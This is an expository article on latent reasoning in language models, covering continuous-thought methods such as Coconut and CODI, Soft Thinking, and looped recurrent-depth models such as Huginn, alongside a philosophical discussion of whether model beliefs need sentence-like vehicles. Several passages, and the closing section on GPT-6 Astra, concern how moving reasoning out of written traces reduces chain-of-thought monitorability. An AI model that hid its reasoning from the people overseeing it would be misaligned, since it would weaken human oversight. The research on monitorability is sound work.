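# Reasoning in hidden vectors and whether a language model's beliefs need sentences

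## Written reasoning, hidden vectors and the question about belief

Latent reasoning is a way of running a language model in which some or all of the steps between a question and its answer stay in vectors (lists of numbers) rather than being written as words. A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Such models tend to answer hard problems much better if they first write out their working, which researchers call the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace reads like a person thinking on paper, so it is natural to describe the model as having come to believe what it wrote. A latent-reasoning model produces no such text for the steps that stay in vectors. Whether it also lacks anything like belief in those steps depends on what role the sentences played in the written reasoning.

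Here is a small puzzle as an example. It has four premises. They are "Every dax is a wug" and "Every dax is a zug", followed by "Every wug is a blicket" and, finally, "Rex is a dax". The question is, "Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?"

The answer is "blicket", and it takes two inferences, first that Rex is a wug and then that Rex is a blicket. Saparov and He (2022) introduced puzzles in this style in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They generated chains of "every X is a Y" statements and a worked proof for each, with one sentence per proof step. Some puzzles used real categories such as cats and carnivores, and others used invented words. A model trained on ordinary text may have learned that cats are carnivores and can skip that inference, but it has no fact about daxes to recall. The GPT-3 models they tested were good at single steps, but when several valid steps were available, they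 often chose one that didn't lead to the answer. "Rex is a zug" would be such a step here. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, later built puzzles with more branches to test Coconut, a model that reasons in hidden vectors.

Given the Rex puzzle, a text-reasoning model writes something like "Rex is a dax. Every dax is a wug. Rex is a wug. Every wug is a blicket. Rex is a blicket." A latent-reasoning model goes from the question to "blicket" with no words in between. Suppose it solves this puzzle and a hundred similar ones correctly. Does any state inside it count as the belief that Rex is a wug?

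### From words to vectors and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* outlines. A program first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters. ("Blicket" would probably become two or three tokens, but treating each word as one token is simpler and doesn't affect the discussion here.) The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and at earlier ones. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Some writers use that term only for the last layer's output, but the broader use is common and more convenient here.

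The embedding of "dax" is the same wherever the word occurs. A few layers up, the hidden state at "dax" can differ between "Rex is a dax" and "every dax is a zug", because the layers have mixed in information from the preceding words. The state at "dax" in "Rex is a dax" could already contain information about wugs, long before any sentence about Rex and wugs appears.

To produce a word, the model takes the last hidden state at the final position, $h_t$, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so that, in the notation of Hao and colleagues, the distribution over the next token is

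$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t).$$

In the next step, called decoding, a selection rule picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw. The program adds the token to the text and runs the stack again, repeating this until the answer ends. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, separates these stages and points out that later passes work from the list of tokens, and that the characters on the screen are only a rendering of that list for human readers.

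Decoding discards a good deal of information. Suppose that after "Rex is a" the model gives "wug" a probability of 0.6 and "zug" 0.4, and "wug" is drawn. The embedding that enters the first layer on the next pass is the same as if the probability of "wug" had been 0.99. GPT-2, the small model used in the Coconut work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one choice carries about 16 bits at most, while the hidden state behind it is a list of 768 numbers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes written reasoning as a series of collapses in which every intermediate step is squeezed into a token and read back as ordinary text.

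### Two routes from one step to the next

That description leaves something out, though, since the token is only one of two ways in which an earlier step can affect a later one. The other runs through the hidden states at earlier positions, which the model can still consult. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, give the rule for a standard transformer. Write $h_l^{(i)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. Then

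$$h_l^{(i)} = \mathrm{LayerBlock}_l\big(h_{l-1}^{(i)};\ h_{l-1}^{(0)}, \ldots, h_{l-1}^{(i-1)}\big).$$

Layer 8 at position 30 takes in only what layer 7 produced at positions 0 to 30. To avoid recomputing those earlier results at every pass, the program caches two vectors derived from each one, a key and a value. The key helps determine how heavily a later position draws on the earlier one, and the value is what the later position receives.

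Information on this route can move to later positions and higher layers, but never to lower layers. If a twelve-layer model has worked out by layer 9, at the position of the word "dax", that Rex is a wug, later positions can use that result only from layer 10 onwards. If the step from wugs to blickets depends on something that layer 5 does, the result arrives too late for that layer to use it. No chain of computation on this route can run through more than twelve layers, however long the text grows.

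Researchers can trace the sideways route in a working model. *How to think step-by-step*, a 2024 study of closely related puzzles, starts from the components that write the answer and works back through the layers to find which earlier position supplied the information at each stage and which component put it there.

Information can return from the last layer to the first only through the sampled token, which is chosen at the last layer and fed back into the first as an embedding. Once the model has written "wug", all twelve layers can work on what follows from being a wug. Each written token adds another pass through the stack to the longest possible chain of computation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that in a transformer any long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the trace at some point, and they compare the trace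 to working memory. Their conclusion applies to long series, and two inferences about Rex may well fit inside a single pass. In that case, a model that writes "Rex is a wug" did not strictly need to write it.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, make a stronger claim, that the tokens are the only thing that persists from one pass to the next. This is compatible with the sideways route, because their point about the cache is that it contains nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. If the cache is deleted and the text is kept, the run continues as before. The tokens therefore determine everything that follows, apart from random sampling, while the hidden states at earlier positions still have causal effects along the way. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add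 one word before each reset. The comparison fits the downward route well but understates the sideways one, because a transformer gets its earlier intermediate results back unchanged at every pass and the person at the whiteboard does not.

Latent-reasoning models let results from higher layers get back to lower layers without first being turned into words. A continuous-thought model such as Coconut feeds its last hidden state back in as input, where a text-reasoning model would feed in a word. A recurrent-depth model runs some of its layers several times before it produces each word.

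### Content, vehicle and two kinds of belief

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss". Most philosophers in the English-speaking tradition treat belief as the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Hoping, doubting and supposing are other attitudes a person can have to the same proposition.

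A state's content is what it represents, and its vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for researchers who study the insides of AI systems, recommends the distinction because those researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning the dog's head in a picture and sometimes whatever in the network responds to it. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, adds that a vehicle is a physical state with causal powers, one that helps to produce behaviour. If an observer could read "Rex is a wug" off a pattern in the model, but the pattern made no difference to anything the model went on to do, it would not be a vehicle of the model's belief.

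A vehicle is sentential if it is built like a sentence, from separate parts that can reappear in other combinations and whose order matters. "Every dax is a wug" and "every wug is a dax" use the same words but mean different things, and only the first helps with Rex. The written trace is full of sentential vehicles, but it is much less clear whether a hidden state could be one.

Belief also comes in a stored and an active form. In the encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought. He believes it all year in the stored (or dispositional) sense, but in the active (or occurrent) sense only when he is thinking it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. Occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, the numbers computed during a run, and stored ones in the weights, the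 numbers fixed by training. In the Rex puzzle, training taught the model nothing about Rex or daxes, so its weights hold no belief that Rex is a wug. If the model ever has that belief, it forms it during the run, so the belief is occurrent.

Text in the model's context is not clearly a stored belief or an occurrent one. It is not in the weights, and it stays in the context long after the model has stopped using it. A written sentence is most plausibly part of an occurrent belief while the model is writing it or using it for the next step.

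### The sentential account

Reasoning traces suggest the view that the sentences a model writes while reasoning in text are the vehicles of its occurrent beliefs. For example, the vehicle of the model's belief that Rex is a wug would be the written words "Rex is a wug", which later passes can use.

A well-known earlier version of this idea is the language of thought hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes it as the view that believing whales are mammals means standing in the right relation to a sentence in an inner mental language. On this view, a thinker who infers that Moby Dick is a mammal passes through a series of states, each with its own mental sentence. The Rex trace also moves through a series of sentences, but they are in English and anyone can read them. The philosophers who developed the hypothesis were writing about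 human minds and did not propose applying it to a model's trace.

The sentential account places the belief in the sentence itself. This is a stronger claim than saying that the sentence reports or expresses a belief, which could be located elsewhere, just as a person's belief is not in the sounds they make when they speak. The account also requires the sentence to have its effects because of what it says. Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as an English speaker understands them, and nothing guarantees that the model uses the tokens with that meaning. If "Rex is a wug" worked inside the model as a code for something else, the tokens would still be a vehicle, but not of the belief that Rex is a wug. The account does not cover stored beliefs or answers that a model gives without any reasoning trace.

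Three questions are easy to confuse. Do latent thoughts, the hidden states that stand in for written steps, have any content? If they do, is that content propositional? Was the written sentence ever the vehicle of the belief, even in models that reason in text?

Even if a hidden vector has content, it may not represent a proposition. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a vector that encodes Rex and wugs might represent that Rex is a wug, that Rex is not a wug, or nothing that could be true or false. The question about the written sentence is separate, since it concerns models that reason in text and could be answered without examining a latent one. Someone might hold that the sentence was the vehicle in the text model and that a vector is the vehicle in Coconut.

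Content of the right kind would not be enough for belief either, because a model might represent that Rex is a wug only as a supposition. Chalmers sidesteps the question of whether AI systems have minds at all by allowing for "generalized" attitudes that need no mind. On that reading, even a thermostat can represent the temperature. The dispute over vehicles remains on this looser reading, because it is about where the content is located and what it does there.

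Few authors have asked this question about latent reasoning, and the main answers mostly come from work on human thought or on models that write out their reasoning. One view is that the written sentences carried the beliefs, so a model that stops writing them must either have sentence-like representations among its vectors or lack those beliefs while it reasons. Another is that hidden states carried the beliefs all along and the sentences were a by-product of decoding. A third is that belief does not require sentence-like representations, because what makes a system believe that Rex is a wug is how it is disposed to act and infer, whatever form the information takes inside it.

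## Models that feed a hidden vector back as their next thought

Most work on continuous-thought models starts from Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). Hao and colleagues developed it at Meta, published it in December 2024 and revised their paper in August 2026. Coconut is an ordinary transformer except for what goes into the first layer after each pass through the stack.

In language mode, Coconut decodes a token after each pass, like any text-reasoning model. In latent mode, it skips decoding and feeds the last hidden state into the first layer, where a token's embedding would normally go. The sizes match because in GPT-2 a hidden state and an embedding are both lists of 768 numbers.

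Special markers in the text switch the model from one mode to the other. If the opening marker is at position $i$, the inputs up to a later position $t$ in latent mode are

$$E_t = [e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{t-1}],$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of a token and $h_j$ is the last hidden state at position $j$. In the Rex puzzle, the question and the opening marker go in first. The pass over them produces $h_i$, the state from which a text-reasoning model would have picked the first word of its first step. Coconut feeds $h_i$ in at the next position, which produces $h_{i+1}$, and so on. After a fixed number of these latent thoughts, the program inserts the closing marker and the model writes its answer in words. Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, but it worked about as well as a fixed number, so they kept the simpler option.

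Researchers can still multiply a latent thought by the output matrix $W$ to see which words score highest, but the model does not use this calculation when it runs.

### What the training rewards

A model trained only on text has never received a hidden state as input, so it has to learn to use one. Hao and colleagues use training data made up of questions, written reasoning steps and answers, and first train the model to write out every step. At stage $k$ they replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent thoughts, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step. They set $c$ to 1 for logic puzzles and 2 for arithmetic. This adapts the earlier iCoT method, which gradually deletes the written steps without replacing them.

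Their own branching logic puzzles form a set called ProsQA. With the Rex puzzle in ProsQA's format, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Latent thoughts | Text the model still learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Rex is a dax. Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a blicket. Rex is a blicket. |
| 1 | 1 | Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a blicket. Rex is a blicket. |
| 2 | 2 | Every wug is a blicket. Rex is a blicket. |
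| 3 | 3 | Rex is a blicket. |

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, covers only the text in the right-hand column. Write $Q$ for the question, $z$ for the latent thoughts, $y$ for the written steps and $a$ for the answer. At stage $k$ the loss is

$$L_k = -\log P(y_{k+1}, \ldots, y_K, a \mid Q, z_1, \ldots, z_{kc}).$$

The training loss is low when the model gives the correct remaining text a high probability, and it does not include the removed steps. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective encourages a latent thought to help predict what follows, not to compress the step it replaced.

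At stage 1, the single latent thought replaces "Rex is a dax", and it lowers the loss if it makes "Every dax is a wug" easier to predict. A vector could do that by encoding the proposition that Rex is a dax, by making the word "dax" prominent, or by steering later positions towards the right premise in the question. By stage 3 the loss covers only "Rex is a blicket", and any vectors that favour "blicket" over "gorple" will lower it. A latent thought may still encode the missing sentence if that is a good way of predicting the rest, but its position in the sequence is not evidence that it does.

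"Rex is a wug" does not appear in the table, even at stage 0, which is awkward for the sentential account. ProsQA's written steps restate the premises along the path and then give the conclusion, whereas the earlier puzzles of Saparov and He spell out each intermediate conclusion. A text-reasoning model trained on ProsQA can therefore get from daxes to blickets without writing that Rex is a wug. If it believes on the way that Rex is a wug, that belief had no sentence of its own even before Coconut's training removed any sentences.

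### The GPT-2 results

Hao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the accuracies are now mostly of historical interest, but the comparisons between versions are still informative. They tested the versions on ProsQA and on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. For GSM8K, the written steps were bare equations, such as "2/.5=4".

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
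|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Latent thoughts without staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, Coconut achieved two thirds of the improvement that written reasoning gives over answering directly. It generated about 8 tokens per problem, counting latent thoughts, compared with 25 for written reasoning. On ProsQA, Coconut did far better than written reasoning, which barely improved on answering directly. Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's advantage there to a kind of breadth-first search, in which one latent thought represents several branches of the puzzle at once.

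The pause-token version makes that explanation harder to accept as it stands. A pause token is a filler that always has the same learned embedding, so it gives the model extra positions to compute at without bringing anything back from the last layer to the first. With pause tokens the model scored 96.6% on ProsQA, which is within the run-to-run variation of Coconut's 97.0%. With no extra positions it scored 95.5%, and iCoT, which also has none, reached 98.2%. Without the staged training, Coconut did no better than a model that answered directly. The gain on ProsQA therefore comes almost entirely from gradually removing the written steps rather than from feeding hidden states back. The shortest path in a ProsQA puzzle averages 3.8 steps, which may fit within GPT-2's twelve layers.

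On GSM8K, by contrast, replacing latent thoughts with pause tokens lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, so the vectors that Coconut feeds back do contribute something. A search for beliefs in Coconut's latent thoughts is therefore more likely to succeed on arithmetic than on the puzzles that made the model well known. But without staged training, the model did slightly worse on GSM8K with latent thoughts than with no reasoning at all. In these experiments, it learned to use latent thoughts only when training started from written ones.

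### How much a vector can hold

A common argument for latent reasoning is that a vector has room for much more than a word. One GPT-2 token conveys at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits, while a hidden state of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up $768 \times 16 = 12{,}288$ bits, nearly 800 times as many. "Every dax is a wug" is five tokens, so it needs no more than 78 bits. A latent thought therefore has enough room for a sentence, or even a whole paragraph.

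The larger figure is an upper limit on storage, though. It counts the different vectors a computer could represent, not how many the model can produce or how many the next layer can distinguish. Two vectors that differ only in the last bit of one number count as different, but they usually have almost the same effect. The pause-token result on ProsQA is another reason not to equate capacity with use, since an input that never varied did as well as one with room for 12,288 bits.

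In one sense, Coconut's latent thoughts also add no information. The program makes no random choices in latent mode, so the question determines every latent thought, just as the numbers in a long multiplication determine its answer. A latent thought is useful because it gives the next pass the result of earlier computation, and its size in bits does not measure how much computation that took.

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos varied the capacity directly in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (October 2026). They trained one network to compress written reasoning into a block of vectors, and another to generate such a block from a question and use it to answer. With 8 vectors of 512 numbers, the original text could be recovered exactly 96.8% of the time, and the second network answered 47.1% of GSM8K problems correctly. With 32 vectors, exact recovery rose to 99.4% but accuracy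 fell to 25.4%. They attribute the drop to the extra detail in the larger block, all of which the second network has to get right. The figures don't apply to Coconut, because this system generates all its vectors together by gradually removing noise. But the results show that a block of vectors can preserve more of a text and be less useful for reasoning.

The comparison also understates how much information written reasoning can carry. A 25-token trace can convey nearly 400 bits, and the limit of 15.6 bits per token does not apply to information that later steps get from earlier hidden states through attention.

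### CODI and training with a teacher

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *CODI* that under Coconut's staged training, a model can forget at one stage what it learned at the previous one, and that such errors build up. They instead train one network on two tasks at once. As the teacher, it reads the question and learns to write the reasoning steps and the answer. As the student, it reads the same question, produces six latent thoughts, and learns to give the answer. It produces these thoughts by feeding back its last hidden state, which a small extra network first adjusts.

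A third part of the loss links the two tasks. Both end with the prompt "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's. With $M$ layers, the penalty is

$$L_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|,$$

and only the student's states move in response to it. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because the teacher's state there has already drawn on the whole written trace. They also left the last written step out of the teacher's trace, since the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. Including that step reduced GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%, and dropping the penalty reduced it to 24.5%. The full method came within half a point of written reasoning, at 44.1%.

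CODI's penalty applies at only one position, the colon after the last thought, and none of the six latent thoughts has a target of its own. The student is trained to reach the state that the teacher's sentences would have produced, but any thoughts that lead to that state will do, so they need not be translations of the sentences. If the state at the colon contains the teacher's beliefs about the problem, the student may come to share them without any of its thoughts corresponding to a sentence.

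Other methods give each latent thought its own training target. SIM-CoT, for example, adds a second network during training that must write out each reasoning step from the latent thought that replaces it. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this direct supervision and classes Coconut and CODI as indirect. The distinction matters for the question about belief because, under direct supervision, the loss rewards a vector for encoding a sentence. Latent thoughts are therefore trained in quite different ways, and a finding about one method may not hold for another.

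### Soft Thinking and mixtures of words

Soft Thinking, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Soft Thinking*, requires no training at all. At each reasoning step, the program averages the embeddings of the candidate tokens, weighting each by the probability $p_k$ that the model gives it, and feeds in the result:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k\, e(k).$$

Suppose that after "Rex is a" the model gives "wug" a probability of 0.7 and "zug" 0.3, and suppose for simplicity that embeddings have three numbers, with "wug" at $(2, 0, 1)$ and "zug" at $(0, 2, 1)$. The next input is

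$$0.7 \times (2, 0, 1) + 0.3 \times (0, 2, 1) = (1.4,\ 0.6,\ 1).$$

The mixture keeps some of the information that decoding discards about how close the choice was. Its meaning depends on how the later layers respond to it, and *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that these layers mostly follow the most probable word in the mixture. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether $(1.4, 0.6, 1)$ represents that Rex is probably a wug, that Rex is a wug or a zug, or that Rex is something in between.

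The average is also a much more restricted input than Coconut's, because a mixture always lies in the region spanned by the word embeddings, whereas a raw hidden state can lie anywhere. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) gives this restriction as the reason models can use mixtures without further training. Zhang and colleagues tried Coconut's method on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, without training the model first. It solved none of the problems on a maths test and a coding test, and ran to the length limit every time. Soft Thinking solved 83.3% of the same maths problems and 62.7% of the coding problems.

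Part of the explanation is that small and large models often handle embeddings differently. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn words into embeddings and to turn hidden states into word scores, so its last hidden states and its embeddings are at least roughly comparable. Models above about 7 billion parameters usually use two separate matrices, so a hidden state fed in as a word is the wrong kind of vector. Soft Thinking avoids the mismatch by feeding back a vector computed from the word probabilities. Across four maths and science tests, it raised QwQ-32B's average accuracy from 83.8% with ordinary sampling to 86.3%, and used about 12% fewer tokens. But Zhang and colleagues report the best of several settings, so some of that gain may come from choosing among them.

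### Larger models and harder problems

Coconut has not scaled well. In the revised paper, Hao and colleagues compare it with answering directly on two larger Llama models. Coconut raised accuracy on GSM8K from 26.0% to 31.7% with 3 billion parameters, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% with 8 billion. They suggest that larger models find it harder to switch to latent reasoning because they have been trained on so much text. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) found that Coconut's average accuracy dropped from 50.3% to 41.5% at 8 billion parameters, below that of written reasoning, and attributes the drop to the separate matrices.

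CODI does better, but it falls further behind written reasoning as models grow. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) measured the gap in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* and proposed a method of their own, LOTUS, to close it. These are their GSM8K results:

| Model | Written reasoning | CODI | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 42.7% | 42.0% | 44.1% |
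| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 58.4% | 52.7% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% |

Unlike Coconut, LOTUS refines its latent positions together, by running the whole model over them repeatedly, and trains each one towards the corresponding token of a written reasoning step. The Llama versions set aside 25 positions for each step, 150 in all. At 3 billion parameters, the same design without those token targets scored 63.3%. When Fan and colleagues used full English sentences as the written steps, LOTUS scored 68.1% against 68.4% for written reasoning, and its reasoning phase took about a seventh of the time. So the method that has come closest to written reasoning at this size trains its vectors to match the words of the sentences they replace, though it still computes its answer from the vectors without turning them into words first.

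Another way to improve latent thoughts is to reward the model for correct answers without constraining the thoughts themselves. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by applying reinforcement learning to trained Coconut and CODI models. With Llama at 1 billion parameters, CODI ended up 1.17 points ahead of written reasoning on GSM8K. But CODI's own accuracy barely rose, from 55.2% to 55.3%, which implies a score of about 54.1% for written reasoning. Shen and colleagues measured 61.6% for written reasoning with a Llama model of the same size, so CODI's lead depends on a weak baseline. The clearer benefit was that, after reinforcement learning, the models more often found at least one correct answer in eight or sixteen tries.

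GSM8K with short, tidy traces is also an easy case. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) used MATH, which has much harder problems, and traces of hundreds of tokens that the models had written themselves. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 52.8% of the problems with written reasoning and at most 14.5% with CODI. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 23.8% and 9.9%. Both models did worse with twenty latent thoughts than with ten. Yerram and colleagues did not test LOTUS, so it is unclear whether its word-by-word targets would help with traces this long.

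The strongest results with larger models come from systems that keep some written reasoning. In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B begin with a series of latent thoughts and then write out a solution while still having access to those thoughts. After training, it solved 80.0% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 70.0% for written reasoning alone, a difference of only three problems. It also used a third fewer tokens. The model still writes thousands of words per problem, so on the sentential account its beliefs could be in that text for most of the run.

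Research on what latent thoughts contain has mostly used small models. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li, Bai and colleagues reproduced Coconut and CODI on models with up to 4 billion parameters to test which thoughts affect the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) used models with up to 8 billion.

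## Models that repeat their layers between written words

A recurrent-depth model repeats some of its layers before each word, so it does more computation between words but still writes a trace. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single layer repeatedly. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, the first recurrent-depth language model with billions of parameters.

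### A block of layers in a loop

Huginn has two opening layers, a core block of four layers, and two closing layers. The opening layers turn the tokens $x$ into vectors $e$. The core runs $r$ times on a separate state $s$, and the closing layers turn the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token. If $P$, $R$ and $C$ stand for the three groups of layers, then

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

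The second expression sets the starting state $s_0$ to random noise, so $s_0$ contains nothing about the question. The core gets all its information about the text from $e$, which it receives again on every pass. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which starts from an arbitrary guess and repeatedly improves it using the data. If the core received the data only at the start, the result would depend on the starting state. Starting from noise and supplying $e$ on every pass are meant to make the state settle in the same place whatever the noise was. In that case, only the early states differ from run to run, so the later passes are the better place to look for the vehicle of a belief.

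With $r$ passes through the core, the model applies $2 + 4r + 2$ layers in series. That is 8 layers for one pass and 132 for 32 passes, although the model stores the weights of only 8.

Because the core layers repeat, the lower ones can use what the higher ones computed on the previous pass. If the early passes establish that Rex is a wug, a later pass can apply the same four layers to that result and infer that Rex is a blicket. The design doesn't require the model to make one inference per pass, but repeating the layers lets it chain many more inferences before it has to write anything.

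Geiping and colleagues trained their model on ordinary text. They drew the number of passes at random for each batch, with an average of about 32, and computed the loss only on the next-token prediction after the last pass. Unlike Coconut's training, theirs didn't require written solutions that are removed in stages. In both methods, the intermediate states have no targets of their own.

Two training runs failed before the third succeeded. In one, the hidden states at all positions became almost identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, and 32 passes predicted text no better than one. A loop in the architecture is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons in it, and the test is whether the output improves with more passes.

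### What the extra passes do

It does in the finished Huginn. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions with an easy and a hard version, and guessing scores 25%.

| Passes through the core | Layers in series | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 38.2% |

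Most of the gain on easy questions comes in the first eight passes, while accuracy on hard ones is still near chance after four. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, scored by a slightly different rule, stopped rising after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained no examples and after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50. So the passes seem to use what is in the prompt, which is also where the premises about Rex would be.

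The biggest change was on the GSM8K maths problems, where accuracy rose from zero with one pass per word to 34.8% with 32. The model saw eight worked examples and wrote out its own steps in this test, so looping did not replace written reasoning. With only one pass, the model could not produce written reasoning that worked.

The one-pass scores exaggerate the benefit of looping, since Huginn's training rarely used so few passes. Geiping and colleagues provide a better comparison with a matching model they trained on the same data without the loop. After 180 billion tokens, that model solved 1.8% of the GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 9.0%. But Huginn also did far more computation per word. At its full 32 passes, it uses nearly as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, about nine times its own size. The advantage is modest when researchers hold computation equal. Raschka describes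 a September 2026 study, SMELT, which estimates that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

In a 2025 study that Raschka summarises, repeating the layers improved performance on multi-step maths but left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged. This fits the distinction between stored and occurrent belief, because extra passes give the model more steps in which to form occurrent beliefs during a run without adding anything to its weights.

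### How this differs from Coconut

Coconut puts each latent thought at a new position in the sequence, where no word appears, while Huginn repeats its layers at a single position before producing a word. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that written reasoning and Coconut's latent thoughts both lengthen the sequence the model has to attend to, while looping does not. However, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that every pass through the loop takes extra time and, in the standard implementation, stores its own keys and values, so a block that runs ten times needs ten times as much memory for them as a block that runs once.

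In its basic form, Huginn starts the state for each new word from noise instead of carrying over the final state from the previous word. On each pass, later positions can still attend to earlier ones through the stored keys and values, but only the written word links the end of one computation to the start of the next. The difference from an ordinary transformer is that Huginn can run 132 layers between two words.

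Geiping and colleagues also tried two shortcuts that loosen this restriction without further training. One starts each new word from the previous word's final state instead of from noise, which saved one or two passes per word. This resembles Coconut, except that the model still writes the words. But if the state does settle in the same place from any starting point, carrying it over makes the model faster without giving it new information.

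The other shortcut saves memory by letting later passes overwrite the keys and values of earlier ones. If there is room for sixteen passes, the seventeenth overwrites the first, so a new position on its first pass reads what an earlier position computed on its seventeenth. The result of a late pass can therefore reach an early pass at a later position without going through a word. Huginn's score on a conversation test did not fall with room for only four passes. The score doesn't show whether the model used this route, but the claim that everything has to go through the text is not strictly true of a model run this way.

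Other designs mix the two approaches. Raschka describes a "full-bandwidth" transformer from August 2026 that uses a learned gate to combine each new word with the hidden state that produced it, then takes the result as input. A version with a billion parameters wrote shorter traces on maths problems and was at least as accurate. Its traces were no longer shorter after it was further trained to follow instructions.

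### Looped models that people can download

Several developers have since released looped models that make far fewer passes than Huginn. Nanbeige4.2-3B, from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 in series. Its developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a more capable looped model, released on November 20. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token. It uses 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion parameters on each token, or 5.4 billion counting repeated uses. The two extra passes add 2 billion, which implies that the looped layers account for only about 1 billion of the 3.4 billion. The loop increases the work per token by about 60%, far less than Huginn's sixteenfold increase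 in depth.

The company also released a research variant whose number of passes can be changed, and used it to measure how much the model can do without writing its reasoning down. The results are given as a time horizon, which rates the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long they would take a person. Without written reasoning, the variant's horizon was 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice the number used in training. It showed no such improvement on tests of factual knowledge.

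As with Huginn, a model trained to use several passes may do unusually badly with one, and an ordinary model using the same compute might manage more than 16 seconds. Still, both figures come from the same weights, so only the number of passes can explain the difference.

When the variant could write out its reasoning, more passes through its layers made its traces shorter, apparently because the model had moved some of its reasoning out of the text. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the traces stayed legible.

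### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the model's better performance would make it reveal less of its thinking. Dong Jing's Chinese summary, *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth. The summary also says that OpenAI was limiting the number of loops to keep the chain of thought visible, and that other leading laboratories were discussing similar methods.

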